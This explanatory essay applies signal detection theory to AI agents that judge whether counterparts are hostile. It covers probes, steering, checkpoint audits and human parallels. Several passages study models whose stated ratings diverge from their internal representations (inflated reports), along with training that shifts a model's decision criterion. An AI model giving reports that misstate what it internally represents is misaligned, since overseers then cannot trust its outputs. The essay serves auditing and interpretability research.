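Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, separated the two kinds of bias by changing what each answer meant. Participants saw a striped disc tilted slightly from horizontal and pressed a key to say whether it pointed up or down relative to an imagined reference, which was on the right in some trials and on the left in others. "Down" means a clockwise tilt with the reference on the right and a counterclockwise tilt with it on the left. A participant who sees every disc as rotated clockwise will report clockwise tilts too often in both versions, whereas one who favours the "down" key will report too many with the reference on the right and too few with it on the left.

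If δ_S is the sensory bias and δ_D the decisional bias, the crossing points of the two curves are

τ (right) = δ_D − δ_S

τ (left) = −δ_D − δ_S

One curve gives only the difference between the sensory bias, δ_S, and the decisional bias, δ_D. With two curves, δ_D is half the difference between the crossing points, and δ_S is half their sum with the sign reversed. Of 32 participants, 30 had a significant sensory bias and 15 had a significant decisional one. In the first experiment, the sensory biases were about three times as large as the decisional ones. *The length of a piece of string* adapts the design to length judgments by asking participants which stimulus is larger in one condition and which is smaller in the other.

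Dong and colleagues used this same arithmetic on language models with reversed questions. For an AI agent, it isolates the preference for an answer word but not a low cut-off for hostility. If B needs little evidence to conclude that a supplier means harm, it will do so whether the hostile answer is "Yes" or "No", and the calculation will attribute this lean to the evidence.

Some participants might have preferred whichever key meant "clockwise", so Linares and colleagues also asked whether the disc was aligned with the reference or not. A preference for "clockwise" gives no reason to choose either answer to that question, and the share of "aligned" answers should peak at the tilt that looks horizontal to the participant. The sensory biases from this task correlated at .81 with those from the original task, so most of the bias that the reversal had classed as sensory did come from perception.

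A tester could do the same with an agent by asking, for each case on the ambiguity scale, whether hostile and harmless intent are about equally likely. Agent D judges intent hostile half the time at −1. If its "equally likely" answers also peak at −1, its evidence is shifted toward hostility. If they peak at 0, it sees the cases correctly but has a low cut-off for accusing.

### Four tests for an AI agent

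An AI agent's stated probabilities and ratings may not match what it represents internally, so there are three versions of agent B to tell apart. B may have accurate evidence and a low cut-off. It may have evidence inflated by 0.5 and a neutral cut-off. Or it may represent each case accurately but overstate the hostility by 0.5 in everything it says about the case. The table gives the expected results for each version if half the suppliers are hostile.

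| Test | Low cut-off | Inflated evidence | Inflated report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, false-alarm rate | .93, .31 | .93, .31 | .93, .31 |
| Stated probability of hostility for an evenly balanced case | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Stated probability above which B accuses | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Verdict on a record with no behaviour in it | Leans "hostile" | No lean | Leans "hostile" |
| Boundaries between confidence classes | The middle one is low | All are low by 0.5 | All are low by 0.5 |
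| Probe reading for an evenly balanced case | Neutral | Leans hostile | Neutral |

As in the payoff test, the tester should ask for the probability in a separate conversation. In the low cut-off version, B's percentages are correct, but B accuses any supplier it rates above 27%. In the inflated evidence version, B doesn't accuse a supplier until its rating reaches 50%, but only 27% of the suppliers it rates at 50% are hostile. The tester needs the true answers to notice this. In the prisoner's dilemma with accidental defections, the tester can calculate the correct log-odds for every record and plot the agent's stated log-odds against them. Inflated evidence raises the line by a constant amount, here 1, while overconfidence alone makes it steeper.

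A single stated probability is a good measure of what guides a capable model's decisions. When Smolin and Wilder predicted the best models' answers about a case, one numerical probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. It gave much less for weak models, so one probability is not enough to draw conclusions about them. Even a consistent stated probability is part of the model's report, so it can't show whether the evidence or the report is inflated.

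A neutral anchor is a case whose correct answer is known to lie exactly between "hostile" and "not hostile". Morgan and colleagues define a "natural criterion" as one that observers can adopt from a verbal instruction alone, without examples or feedback, such as whether three dots are in line. Hostility has no natural null point, but a tester can build one by telling the agent that half the suppliers are hostile and then showing it a record in which the supplier hasn't done anything yet. If B inflates the evidence when it reads messages, its lean should vanish here, because an empty record contains nothing to inflate. If the lean remains, the cause is a low cut-off, an inflated report, or a belief that hostile suppliers are more common than the prompt states. The tester should also reverse the question, because a preference for a word has the most influence when there is no evidence. An agent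 may sensibly decline to judge an empty record, but then the tester learns nothing about its lean.

Confidence ratings can separate a shift in the evidence from a shift in the report only when the boundaries between rating classes move by different amounts, because adding a constant to the evidence has the same effect as lowering every boundary by that constant. Suppose an unbiased agent with a d′ of 2 answers "hostile, certain" when the evidence exceeds 2.5, which happens for 31% of hostile suppliers and 0.6% of harmless ones. If training adds 0.5 to all its evidence, these shares rise to 50% and 2%. The agent could also produce this rise by lowering all its boundaries by 0.5, so the result is ambiguous. If training only teaches it to say "hostile" when it is unsure, the shares stay the same while the overall number of accusations rises, which points to a shift in the cut-off.

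The probe test is the only one of the four that examines the model's internal states as well as its answers, so it requires access to those states. The tester trains the probe on cases unrelated to the test, then puts its readings and the agent's ratings on a common scale. If the rating is high, a neutral probe reading points to an inflated report, and an equally high reading points to inflated evidence. If the rating and the probe reading are both neutral but the agent still accuses, its cut-off for accusing is low.

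### Motives inside a model and in its ratings

Wu and Shi made this comparison for the language model Gemma 4 12B, using the story of the physician Dr Bauer, who discovers a colleague's billing fraud. The story has four endings, in which he keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the clinic's compliance office, to the authorities or to a national newspaper. For each ending, the model answered as 200 simulated people of varying age, gender and student status. It rated twelve statements about Dr Bauer from 1 to 6, three for each of four motives. Duty and concern for others are benevolent motives. The researchers class the other two, self-interest and the wish to harm or humiliate someone, as malevolent.

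Each prompt ended just before the model gave its rating, and the researchers took two measurements at that point. One was the model's rating, calculated as the average of the digits 1 to 6 weighted by the probability the model gave each. The other came from a probe applied to the model's internal state. The researchers had trained one probe for each motive on short texts about 70 everyday events, such as telling a coach or a landlord about a problem. Each event appeared in four versions that differed only in the sentence stating the person's motive, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the event. Three volunteers who read the texts agreed with the intended motive in 98% of their judgments.

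To compare the readings, the researchers converted both to a scale defined by these texts:

index = (reading − average for texts stating the opposite motive) / (average for texts stating the motive − average for texts stating the opposite motive)

A value of 1 means that the motive registers as strongly for Dr Bauer as for a person whose text states it outright. The opposite of duty is the wish to harm, and the opposite of concern for others is self-interest.

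Wu and Shi registered their competing hypotheses and their decision rule in advance, based on the two endings in which Dr Bauer reports to the clinic or to the authorities. For the benevolent motives, the rating could match the internal reading or exceed it. For the malevolent ones, it could match the internal reading or fall short, as it would if the model had learned not to voice suspicions that it represents internally. The results were:

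| Motive | Reports to | Internal reading | Rating | Rating minus internal reading (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Clinic | 0.69 | 1.18 | +0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) |
| Duty | Authorities | 0.66 | 1.26 | +0.61 (0.40 to 0.84) |
| Concern for others | Clinic | 0.05 | 0.79 | +0.74 (0.58 to 0.97) |
| Concern for others | Authorities | 0.08 | 0.75 | +0.67 (0.49 to 0.87) |
| Self-interest | Clinic | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.13) |
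| Self-interest | Authorities | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.03 (−0.20 to 0.15) |
| Wish to harm | Clinic | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 (−0.12 to 0.06) |
| Wish to harm | Authorities | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.15 (−0.15 to 0.06) |

The malevolent motives were weak both inside the model and in its ratings, which fits a shift in the evidence. The benevolent motives were stronger in the ratings than inside the model, which fits an inflated report. The model even rated Dr Bauer's sense of duty higher than that of people whose texts stated that they acted from duty.

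The result for the benevolent motives is more secure. All four intervals are far from zero, and the result held when the researchers moved the scale's zero point in two other ways. They found no difference for the malevolent motives, but that doesn't prove there is none. For the wish to harm, the estimates are −0.12 and −0.15, right at the lower ends of their intervals, so the analysis can't exclude a modest suppression. For comparison, a sentence giving Dr Bauer a grudge against his colleague raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

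The confirmatory run matched the pilot's values to within 0.02, but this was a fairly easy test because only the simulated people were new, and their age, gender and student status hardly affected the readings. A new scenario would have been a harder test.

The researchers then changed the model's internal state and measured the effect on its ratings, a technique called steering. They took the difference between the average internal state for texts stating a motive and for texts stating its opposite. They multiplied this difference by a factor, α, and added it to the state at the answer position in one of the model's 48 layers. Before steering, the model's ratings averaged 0.70 points below people's for the wish to harm and 0.89 below for self-interest. Steering toward each motive raised its rating smoothly to the human level, at α = 0.88 for the wish to harm and 0.92 for self-interest. The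 rating for concern for others started 0.53 points above people's and fell to the human level with steering in the opposite direction at α = 0.27.

The duty rating behaved differently. It started 0.37 points above the human rating and barely moved until α reached 0.8, then dropped steeply to 0.80 points below the human rating at α = 1. The researchers couldn't say where in the model the extra duty arises.

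Steering also affected motives it wasn't aimed at. At α = 0.88, pushing the model toward the wish to harm raised its ratings of that motive by 0.70 points and its ratings of self-interest by even more, 0.83 points. It also raised the ratings of concern for others, which were already too high. No single push reproduced the human ratings of all four motives.

Wu and Shi also collected ratings from four of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, all four rated his concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, and rated him as less self-interested and less intent on harm. The models' internal states are not accessible, so the similar ratings could come from a different mixture of weak signals and inflated reports. An Anthropic programme supported one of the two researchers, and they state that the company had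 no part in the design or analysis.

The study examines the internals of only one model, which has 12 billion parameters, and uses one main scenario. It tests an onlooker's view of motives, not threats to the model's own task. Because Dr Bauer is fictional, the results give neither d′ nor c. There are no probe readings for the human participants, so "weak" means weak compared with texts that state the motive, and the study can't show that people form a stronger internal impression of malice than the model does.

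Still, it shows that the right remedy depends on the source of the lean. Wu and Shi argue that a model's owner can correct an inflated report at the output, for example by calibrating the model's ratings against human data. A weak internal signal requires a change to the model itself. If developers only trained the model to mention malice more often, they would create the same mismatch that already exists in its ratings of duty. Wu and Shi suggest using the same method for models that attribute too much malice.

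### What a probe can and cannot prove

A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the values in a model's internal states can predict a property. But the probe may be detecting something else that correlates with that property in the training texts. For example, a probe trained on rude hostile suppliers and polite harmless ones may have learned to detect rudeness.

Wu and Shi checked for this in several ways. They used only layers where the probe ranked texts about unseen events correctly at least 80% of the time (an AUC of .8). The reading had to stay almost unchanged when they added an irrelevant sentence saying that Dr Bauer acted on a Tuesday afternoon. They also required that a sentence denying that he wanted to harm his colleague not register as a wish to harm. When the scenario stated a wish to harm outright, the reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01, so the probe could detect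 that motive in this story.

One check went less well. A sentence about Dr Bauer competing with his colleague for a position raised the model's rating of his self-interest by 0.50, but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.32. The rivalry evidently affected the model's rating, and the probe largely missed it. A probe reads one direction in the model's internal states, and information along other directions doesn't affect its reading. The model may therefore still represent the motive in another form when the probe reads near zero.

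A high probe reading doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Suppose a model's internal state contains two numbers for each supplier, s for signs of harmful intent and t for curtness of tone, and its log-odds of answering "hostile" are 0.1s + 2t. A probe trained on labelled cases can read s and separate hostile suppliers from harmless ones almost perfectly, even though the model's answers depend mostly on tone.

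In Laubrock's study of human and AI texts, probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' own answers didn't, and often rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A moved cut-off can't explain this reversal, because it affects all texts alike and leaves their ranking unchanged. The models must have used the available information with the wrong sign, or used different information.

Steering tests whether a model uses what a probe reads, but the result depends on the direction chosen. In an earlier experiment, Wu and Shi pushed the model's internal state along the direction defined by the probe's own weights. Shifts of up to five times the distance between the two kinds of text hardly moved the rating, and larger ones left the model unable to answer with a digit. Steering along the difference between the average states for the two kinds of text worked much better, but it also moved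 several motives at once. If steering changes the ratings, the model's answers depend on something in that direction, though not necessarily only on the motive in question. When the ratings don't change, the direction may be the wrong one.

A tester with a labelled set of hostile and harmless suppliers can go further than Wu and Shi could, by calculating d′ for both the probe and the agent's answers on the same cases. If the probe's d′ is much higher, the agent contains evidence that it doesn't use in its answers, so training it to use that evidence may help more than moving its cut-off. The probe's c is less useful because its zero point depends on the probe's training examples. To find out whether an instruction has shifted the agent's evidence, the tester can train the probe once, apply it unchanged with and without the instruction, and check whether the readings for the same suppliers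 differ.

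## Testing whether training moved the criterion

Post-training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant in several stages. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations, and in later stages it learns to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved at one stage of training. If a buying agent accuses more suppliers after an update, its owner needs to know whether the training lowered its criterion or made it worse at telling hostile suppliers from harmless ones. The owner can find out by running the checkpoints from before and after the update on the same cases.

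### Three outcomes with the same false-alarm rate

Suppose that before training, the agent called 84% of hostile suppliers and 16% of harmless ones hostile, so its d′ was 2 and its c was 0. After training, it calls 31% of harmless suppliers hostile. We also need its new hit rate to tell whether training changed its criterion, its sensitivity, or both.

| Checkpoint | H | FA | d′ | c | Accuracy if half are hostile |
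|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | .84 | .16 | 2 | 0 | .84 |
| After: criterion shift | .93 | .31 | 2 | −0.5 | .81 |
| After: loss of sensitivity | .69 | .31 | 1 | 0 | .69 |
| After: mixture | .84 | .31 | 1.5 | −0.25 | .77 |

If hits rise to 93%, the agent now has agent B's rates, and its owner can undo the change by raising the threshold. If hits fall to 69%, it has agent A's rates, and no threshold will restore its old performance, so the owner has to train it again or go back to the earlier checkpoint.

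The mixture is harder to interpret because a single cause may have changed both numbers. Suppose training made harmless suppliers look half a standard deviation more hostile and changed nothing else. The two curves would then be 1.5 standard deviations apart, and the midpoint between them would have moved up by 0.25. The cut-off would not have moved, but c would be −0.25 because it is measured from the midpoint. Training on many stories in which a curt message precedes a fraud could have this effect. A lower cut-off combined with noisier evidence would produce the same two rates, so the tester should look at the graded ratings of harmless and hostile cases separately. The shift in this example would raise the ratings of harmless cases and leave those of hostile cases unchanged.

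### The audit in six steps

1. Freeze the cases, the prompt, the answer format and the scoring rules before looking at any results, and keep the cases out of the training data. Scoring rules matter more than they seem to. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), a study of how cues in a prompt bias a model's answers, two measured effects of training shrank by a quarter to a third when the researchers also counted answer letters that were joined to an opening bracket.
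2. Run the frozen test on the checkpoints immediately before and after the training in question. Some developers publish a checkpoint for every stage. If the checkpoints are closed, use successive released versions and save all the answers, since the owner may withdraw an old version. This shows that the product changed but not that training changed it, because a company can alter hidden instructions or filters in the same release.
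3. Calculate d′ and c for each checkpoint, and estimate the changes with a paired bootstrap, which uses the same resampled cases for both checkpoints.
4. Decide in advance how large a change in d′ would matter, and test whether the actual change is smaller than that.
5. Train a control copy from the same starting checkpoint, for the same number of steps and on the same sort of material, but without the ingredient under suspicion. Any fine-tuning changes a model a little, and the control shows how much.
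6. Repeat the test in settings unlike the training data, and with the question reversed.

The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong. With 200 hostile and 200 harmless cases and the criterion shift in the table, c changes by −0.5 with a standard error of about 0.11, so the shift is clear. The estimated change in d′ is 0 with a standard error of about 0.22. This difference is not significant, but its 95% interval runs from −0.44 to +0.44, so the agent could still have lost a fifth of its sensitivity.

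In an equivalence test, the tester sets a margin, say 0.3, and concludes that sensitivity stayed the same only if the whole 90% interval for the change lies between −0.3 and +0.3. (The 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each edge of the margin.) A loss of 0.3 from a d′ of 2 would raise the false-alarm rate of a neutral judge from 16% to 20%, which an owner might tolerate. In the example, the 90% interval runs from −0.37 to +0.37, so the test is inconclusive. If the true change were zero, the tester would need about 950 cases of each kind for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence. These figures treat the two checkpoints' answers as independent. If their estimates of d′ correlated at .5 because the same cases were hard for both, half as many cases would be enough.

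### Training signals that could move a criterion

In reinforcement learning, a program scores each answer and the model learns to give answers that score well. If the program deducts four points for a missed attack and one for a false accusation, an agent with a d′ of 2 scores best with a c of −0.69. It may keep this cut-off when deployed for an owner who considers both errors equally bad.

Unbalanced labels have the same effect. With equal penalties but 80% hostile cases in the training data, the best c is again −0.69. If the agent keeps that criterion and then meets 100 suppliers, 10 of them hostile, it will catch nearly all of the hostile ones but accuse about 34 harmless ones. The best criterion for that mixture is +1.10. With it, the agent would miss about five hostile suppliers and accuse fewer than two harmless ones, cutting total errors from about 35 to 7.

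The third possibility is that the training examples reward suspicion. They may often show an assistant exposing a scam and seldom show one correctly trusting somebody. If every example were hostile, a model could get a perfect score by accusing everyone, and training would not reward it for using the evidence.

Training on balanced labels doesn't guarantee a neutral criterion. Half of the trivia rounds used to fine-tune GPT-4.1-mini as an overseer were malicious, yet its criterion c went from above 2 to about −1.

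Developers can also shift decisions without intending to. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, trained a small language model to predict what happens when a robot arm pushes a cube past an object it must not touch. At first, the model's estimates of the probability of an accident were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average. They then trained it further on comparisons in which a truthful judge picked whichever of two described outcomes was closer to what had happened. An outcome that never occurs in a situation can still win if the other outcome is further from the truth, and each win increases the probability the model gives it. This training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that didn't occur in the simulated situation.

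As a result, the model overestimated the danger, and with the old threshold it rejected safe pushes. Choosing a new threshold recovered the lost utility. A criterion shift would produce the same pattern, but here the evidence was inflated and the threshold hadn't moved. The loss was small, about 3 points of utility per decision in situations from the training set, and averaged under 1 point when the researchers excluded physically impossible outcomes. The test covered only accidents, in one robot task with one model, but its control is worth copying. The researchers trained another copy of the model on outcomes drawn from its own predictions, so any change in that copy came from the training process itself. That copy put at most 1.4 points of probability on outcomes that didn't occur.

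### Moving a criterion on purpose

Dong and colleagues used FLIPACT, their test of whether using a tool is wise, to test whether a criterion can move while sensitivity stays the same. Neither this study nor Laubrock's, described below, measured hostility. In FLIPACT, a lower crossing point τ means a greater readiness to act.

The researchers first moved the criterion by steering. For each model, they trained a probe to predict the model's own "Yes" and "No" answers from its internal states, then added the probe's direction to those states while the model was answering. On a separate test of when to call a tool, this moved the criterion c toward acting in all five models in the main experiment, by 0.52 in Mistral-24B but by only 0.03 in phi-4. Across a set of 16 models, c moved significantly toward acting in 11. Only four of those 11 also passed the control tests, one of which required the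 shift to be at least three times as large as the shift from any of three other directions of equal size.

Steering shifts a model only while it is applied. To put the shift into the model itself, Dong and colleagues used distillation, in which a "student" model learns to copy a "teacher". The teacher was a steered copy of the student. The unsteered student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the first word of the answer. They trained it on 940 questions and tested it on another 940 that shared no tools or situations with the first set. The table gives averages over three training runs, with bootstrap errors for the changes.

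| Model | Slope a, before and after | Change in a | Crossing point τ, before and after | Change in τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, 0.55 | +0.09 ± 0.08 | +2.33, −2.11 | −4.44 ± 0.69 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, 0.73 | −0.01 ± 0.06 | +1.88, +0.86 | −1.02 ± 0.22 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36, 0.35 | −0.02 ± 0.04 | +2.17, +0.30 | −1.86 ± 0.98 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59, 0.42 | −0.17 ± 0.10 | above +3, +0.19 | −3.29 ± 0.83 |

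The crossing point moved toward acting in all four models. Dong and colleagues call a change significant if it is at least twice its error, and the change in gemma-3-12b was just below that threshold. No model's slope changed significantly. Their equivalence test showed that the slope stayed the same to within ±0.12 in Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, but it was inconclusive for the other two models.

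Mistral-24B's slope fell by 29%, which counts as "no significant change" only because the estimate is so imprecise. The 0.12 margin is also generous for gemma-3-12b, because it is a third of that model's slope. The evidence is clearest for Qwen3.5-9B, which has the smallest shift. The researchers' second line of evidence is that the AUC of every student, including Mistral-24B, stayed within 0.02 of its previous value on five other tests.

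Pairs of questions explain how a student can copy a criterion shift without changing its sensitivity. Let ℓ₊ be the log-odds of "Yes" on the question where "Yes" is correct, and ℓ₋ the log-odds on the matching question where it is wrong. Then

D = ℓ₊ − ℓ₋

Σ = ℓ₊ + ℓ₋

D measures how far apart the model's answers to the two questions are, and Σ measures how far both lean toward "Yes". The same measures apply to a hostile and a harmless version of one supplier's message. If the log-odds of "hostile" are −0.5 for the hostile version and −2.5 for the harmless one, D is 2 and the agent calls both harmless. Adding the same number to both log-odds leaves D at 2 but can change the agent's judgments. Adding 1 gives +0.5 and −1.5, so the agent judges both correctly. Adding 3 gives +2.5 and +0.5, so it calls both hostile.

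The students reproduced 88% to 104% of their teachers' shift in Σ. Before distillation, Qwen3-8B answered "No" to both questions in 189 pairs. After distillation, it answered 50 of these pairs correctly and said "Yes" to both questions in 98. Across all pairs, the correct question had the higher log-odds in 69% before distillation and 68–69% after.

The first control, distilling from a copy steered in a random direction of the same size, moved τ at most a fifth as far, but this control was weak because the random direction changed the teachers' log-odds 8 to 40 times less than the real one. Dong and colleagues therefore scaled up two random directions per model until they disturbed the answers as much as the real direction, or as close to that as the model allowed. Four of the eight left τ roughly where it was, and the other four made the model give the same answer to nearly everything. An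 audit's control run should also disturb the answers about as much as the training being tested, since almost any training will seem to have a special effect when compared with a control that barely changes the model.

Most of the shift was a preference for answering "Yes". After distillation, Qwen3-8B chose to act 30 percentage points more often under the standard question, but 11 points less often when the question was reworded so that "No" meant acting, for example by asking whether using the tool was a mistake. To see whether anything else had changed, Dong and colleagues trained other students on an unsteered teacher whose probability of "Yes" had been raised. On two tests where "Yes" wasn't a possible answer, the steered teacher's students moved further toward acting than the "Yes" teacher's students in every run. But for Qwen3-8B, the "Yes" teacher's student also moved, by about half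 as much on one test and three quarters as much on the other. Dong and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training on binary preferences or rewards may shift a model's readiness to act in the same way, but they haven't tested this.

Training the four models on the correct answers raised slopes by about 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 points, and moved τ close to zero. Part of the movement in τ follows from the steeper slope. In Qwen3-8B, if the criterion c had stayed the same and d′ had grown in proportion to the slope a, τ would have fallen from +2.33 to about +0.95. It fell to −0.02, so the criterion moved too. Training on shuffled answers, as a control, lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points. The gain in sensitivity didn't carry over to other tests, so a hostility audit that used only cases resembling the training data would overstate what the agent had learned.

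### What post-training did to another judgment

Laubrock compared how well six base models (models before post-training) and their final versions judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, using the same plain prompt for both. Averaged over the six model families, d′ was 0.34 lower in the final versions, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.56. It was lower in 14 of 18 comparisons, but in two families the average drop was only 0.06 and 0.10.

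For three of the base models, the developers had released a checkpoint after each stage, so Laubrock could see when the change occurred. On textbook summaries, Apertus 1.5 had a d′ of 0.43 before post-training and −0.04 after supervised fine-tuning, and it stayed near zero through the later stages. OLMo 2 went from −0.12 to −0.50 at the same stage and then hardly changed. Other judgments can change at a later stage, so an audit that stops after fine-tuning could miss a shift. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, the final reinforcement-learning stage strengthened the effect of biasing cues in 12 of the 13 tests, and 11 of those increases were significant after correction for multiple tests.

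Post-training doesn't always reduce sensitivity. Laubrock also asked whether negated statements, such as that a city is not in a certain country, were true. The Apertus base model answered "False" almost every time, and its d′ was −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, it judged every pair of statements correctly. A text search of OLMo 2's fine-tuning data found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false and none to judge whether an AI had written something. The Apertus data looked similar. Laubrock suspected that the fine-tuning examples determined which judgments improved, and tested this with a training experiment.

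Each run fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations. Some runs added 1,994 authorship judgments of news articles, with correct labels, random labels, or labels that marked the more formal articles as AI-written regardless of who wrote them. Other runs added questions about the articles' topics. The table shows the d′ of the authorship judgments, averaged over three runs per condition.

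| Texts judged | Nothing added | Correct labels | Formality labels | Random labels | Topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles of the training kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Local newspaper | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

After fine-tuning on about 2,000 correctly labeled examples, the model was excellent at judging whether news was AI-written and good at judging other formal texts, but its judgments of chat messages were inverted. Its d′ for chats was −0.58, meaning that it tended to find the human messages more AI-like than the AI messages, which a moved cut-off can't cause. The features that distinguish AI-written from human-written news point the other way in chats. A probe trained on news in the base model also ranked the chats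 in the wrong order. Its scores correlated at .68 with the fine-tuned models' answers to individual chats, compared with .04 for models trained on random labels.

A buying agent could fail in the same way. If it learns from frauds committed in long, polite emails and then reads short messages in which the hostile suppliers are the curt ones, its judgments may be worse than guessing, and changing its threshold won't help.

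The three runs trained on random labels differed only in the random choices made during training, but their c ranged from −1.10 to +2.33. An audit that compares one trained model with one control could therefore find a large criterion shift by chance, so audits need at least three runs of each.

The experiment doesn't explain the original decline. The runs without added judgments stayed close to the base model, but OLMo 2's official fine-tuning on about 940,000 conversations had lowered d′ on the newspaper and textbook texts to about −0.5 and moved the criterion strongly toward "human". Laubrock says finding the responsible conversations would take runs with a larger share of the original data, or runs that remove or enrich parts of it.

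### People who become suspicious without becoming accurate

Police training is a close human parallel, because police also judge whether someone is hiding something. In a study that Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) recount, participants committed one of four mock crimes and denied it in a taped interview. Observers then judged the tapes. Some observers had first been trained in the Reid technique, an interrogation method that includes reading suspects' behaviour for signs of lying. They were less accurate and more confident than the untrained observers.

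Meissner and Kassin (*He's guilty!*, 2002) showed the tapes to experienced investigators and analysed the answers with signal detection theory. Neither training nor experience affected how well people distinguished lies from truths, but both seemed to make them more inclined to judge a suspect deceptive. The detectives made more false accusations than the students and were more confident.

Both the investigators and the students were told that between a quarter and three quarters of the suspects were lying. A lean toward "lying" would be correct at the upper end of that range, but since both groups heard the same range, it doesn't explain why they differed. A stronger reservation is that nobody tested the investigators before their careers began, so comparing the two groups can't rule out that people who join the police are already more suspicious. Checkpoints of a model don't have this problem,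 since each one is trained from the one before it.

Studies of misinformation games test the same people twice. In the game *Bad News*, players learn the techniques of fake-news producers in order to resist them. *Good News about Bad News* reported that players became better at spotting unreliable posts, by 0.60 standard deviations in a randomised experiment. An earlier study without random assignment had found 0.52. But the game could produce the 0.60 effect by making players trust every post less. If it lowered the ratings of true and false posts alike by 0.60 standard deviations, players would be no better at telling them apart.

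Basol and colleagues had shown their participants three true posts but left them out of the report. In 2023 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data with those posts included, along with data from four other experiments. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes the reanalysis as showing that the games changed response bias and not sensitivity. It also reports a new experiment with the same result, in which players leaned toward judging posts false, with little or no effect on sensitivity. The paper cautions that players may have come to see the posts as less true, or may only have started using the rating scale differently.

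Not all the studies agree. One study in India found that players got better at telling true headlines from fake ones, and this held up in the reanalysis. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a preregistered repeat with Indian headlines. The original study had given everyone the same headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the researchers swapped the sets for some participants. Overall, neither discrimination nor bias changed significantly. A shift toward "false" appeared only among participants who saw the headlines in the original order, and even there the evidence was indecisive. The two sets apparently differed, and such a difference can look like an effect of the game. People need new headlines for the second test because they remember the first, but a model's checkpoints keep no memory of earlier tests, so a tester can and should give them identical cases.

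### Changes that look like a criterion shift

A chat template is the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's, and base models usually have none. A tester who queries a base model with plain text and its post-trained successor through a template changes both the training and the prompt format. In Laubrock's data, Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of 1.64 on textbook summaries before post-training. Afterwards it had 0.68 with the same plain prompt and 0.27 with its template, so about a third of the apparent loss came from the format. OLMo 2 had a d′ of −0.12 before post-training, and afterwards −0.44 with the plain prompt and −0.16 with the template, so the template hid most of the loss.

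Templates need checking even when two checkpoints seem to share one, because developers sometimes alter a template slightly between stages. The tester should report both comparisons, since the plain prompt isolates the effect of training, while the template shows how the agent will behave in real use, where it runs inside one. Rewording the prompt can also change the result. Only 8 of Laubrock's 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three versions of the prompt.

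Ceiling effects can disguise a criterion shift as a loss of sensitivity. Suppose an agent catches all 20 hostile suppliers before and after training, while its false alarms rise from 2 in 20 to 6 in 20. With the log-linear correction, d′ falls from 3.16 to 2.48 and c from −0.40 to −0.74. But if d′ had stayed at 3.16 and only the criterion had moved, the agent would still have caught about 99.6% of hostile suppliers, which rounds to all 20 in a test of this size. The remedy is to use harder cases. More cases also help, because the number of cases limits the highest d′ that can be measured. In Laubrock's analysis, that limit was 3.64 with 100 pairs and 4.54 with 748.

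Unequal spread can create a false gain in d′. After distillation, Qwen3-8B's d′ rose by 0.72 on a test of whether to ask for missing information before solving a problem. Its AUC fell slightly, so Dong and colleagues concluded that the criterion had moved along a curve with a slope of 1.42. A tester who had only yes/no answers and used the usual d′ formula would have reported that training had greatly improved the model's judgment.

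A shift may also occur in only one context, or be much larger in one than in another. For the same distilled Qwen3-8B, c shifted by −1.97 on that test but by only −0.05 on a test of when to call a tool. Whether a shift helps depends on the model's initial bias. Mistral-24B's accuracy rose by about 5 points on the test of missing information, where it had acted too rarely, and fell by nearly 10 on a test where it had already acted too often. An audit of a buying agent should therefore include several kinds of counterpart, such as suppliers, brokers and colleagues' agents, and report the change in c for each.

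Finally, a company may change an agent's system prompt in the same update as its model, and a system prompt alone can move a criterion. If the old model is still available, the tester can run all four combinations:

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | c = 0 | c = −0.4 |
| New model | c = −0.1 | c = −0.5 |

In this invented example, the agent's criterion c has moved by −0.5, but training accounts for only −0.1, so the owner can undo most of the shift by restoring the old prompt. If the old model is no longer available, the tester can still run the new model with the old prompt. If c is then near its former value, most of the shift came from the prompt.
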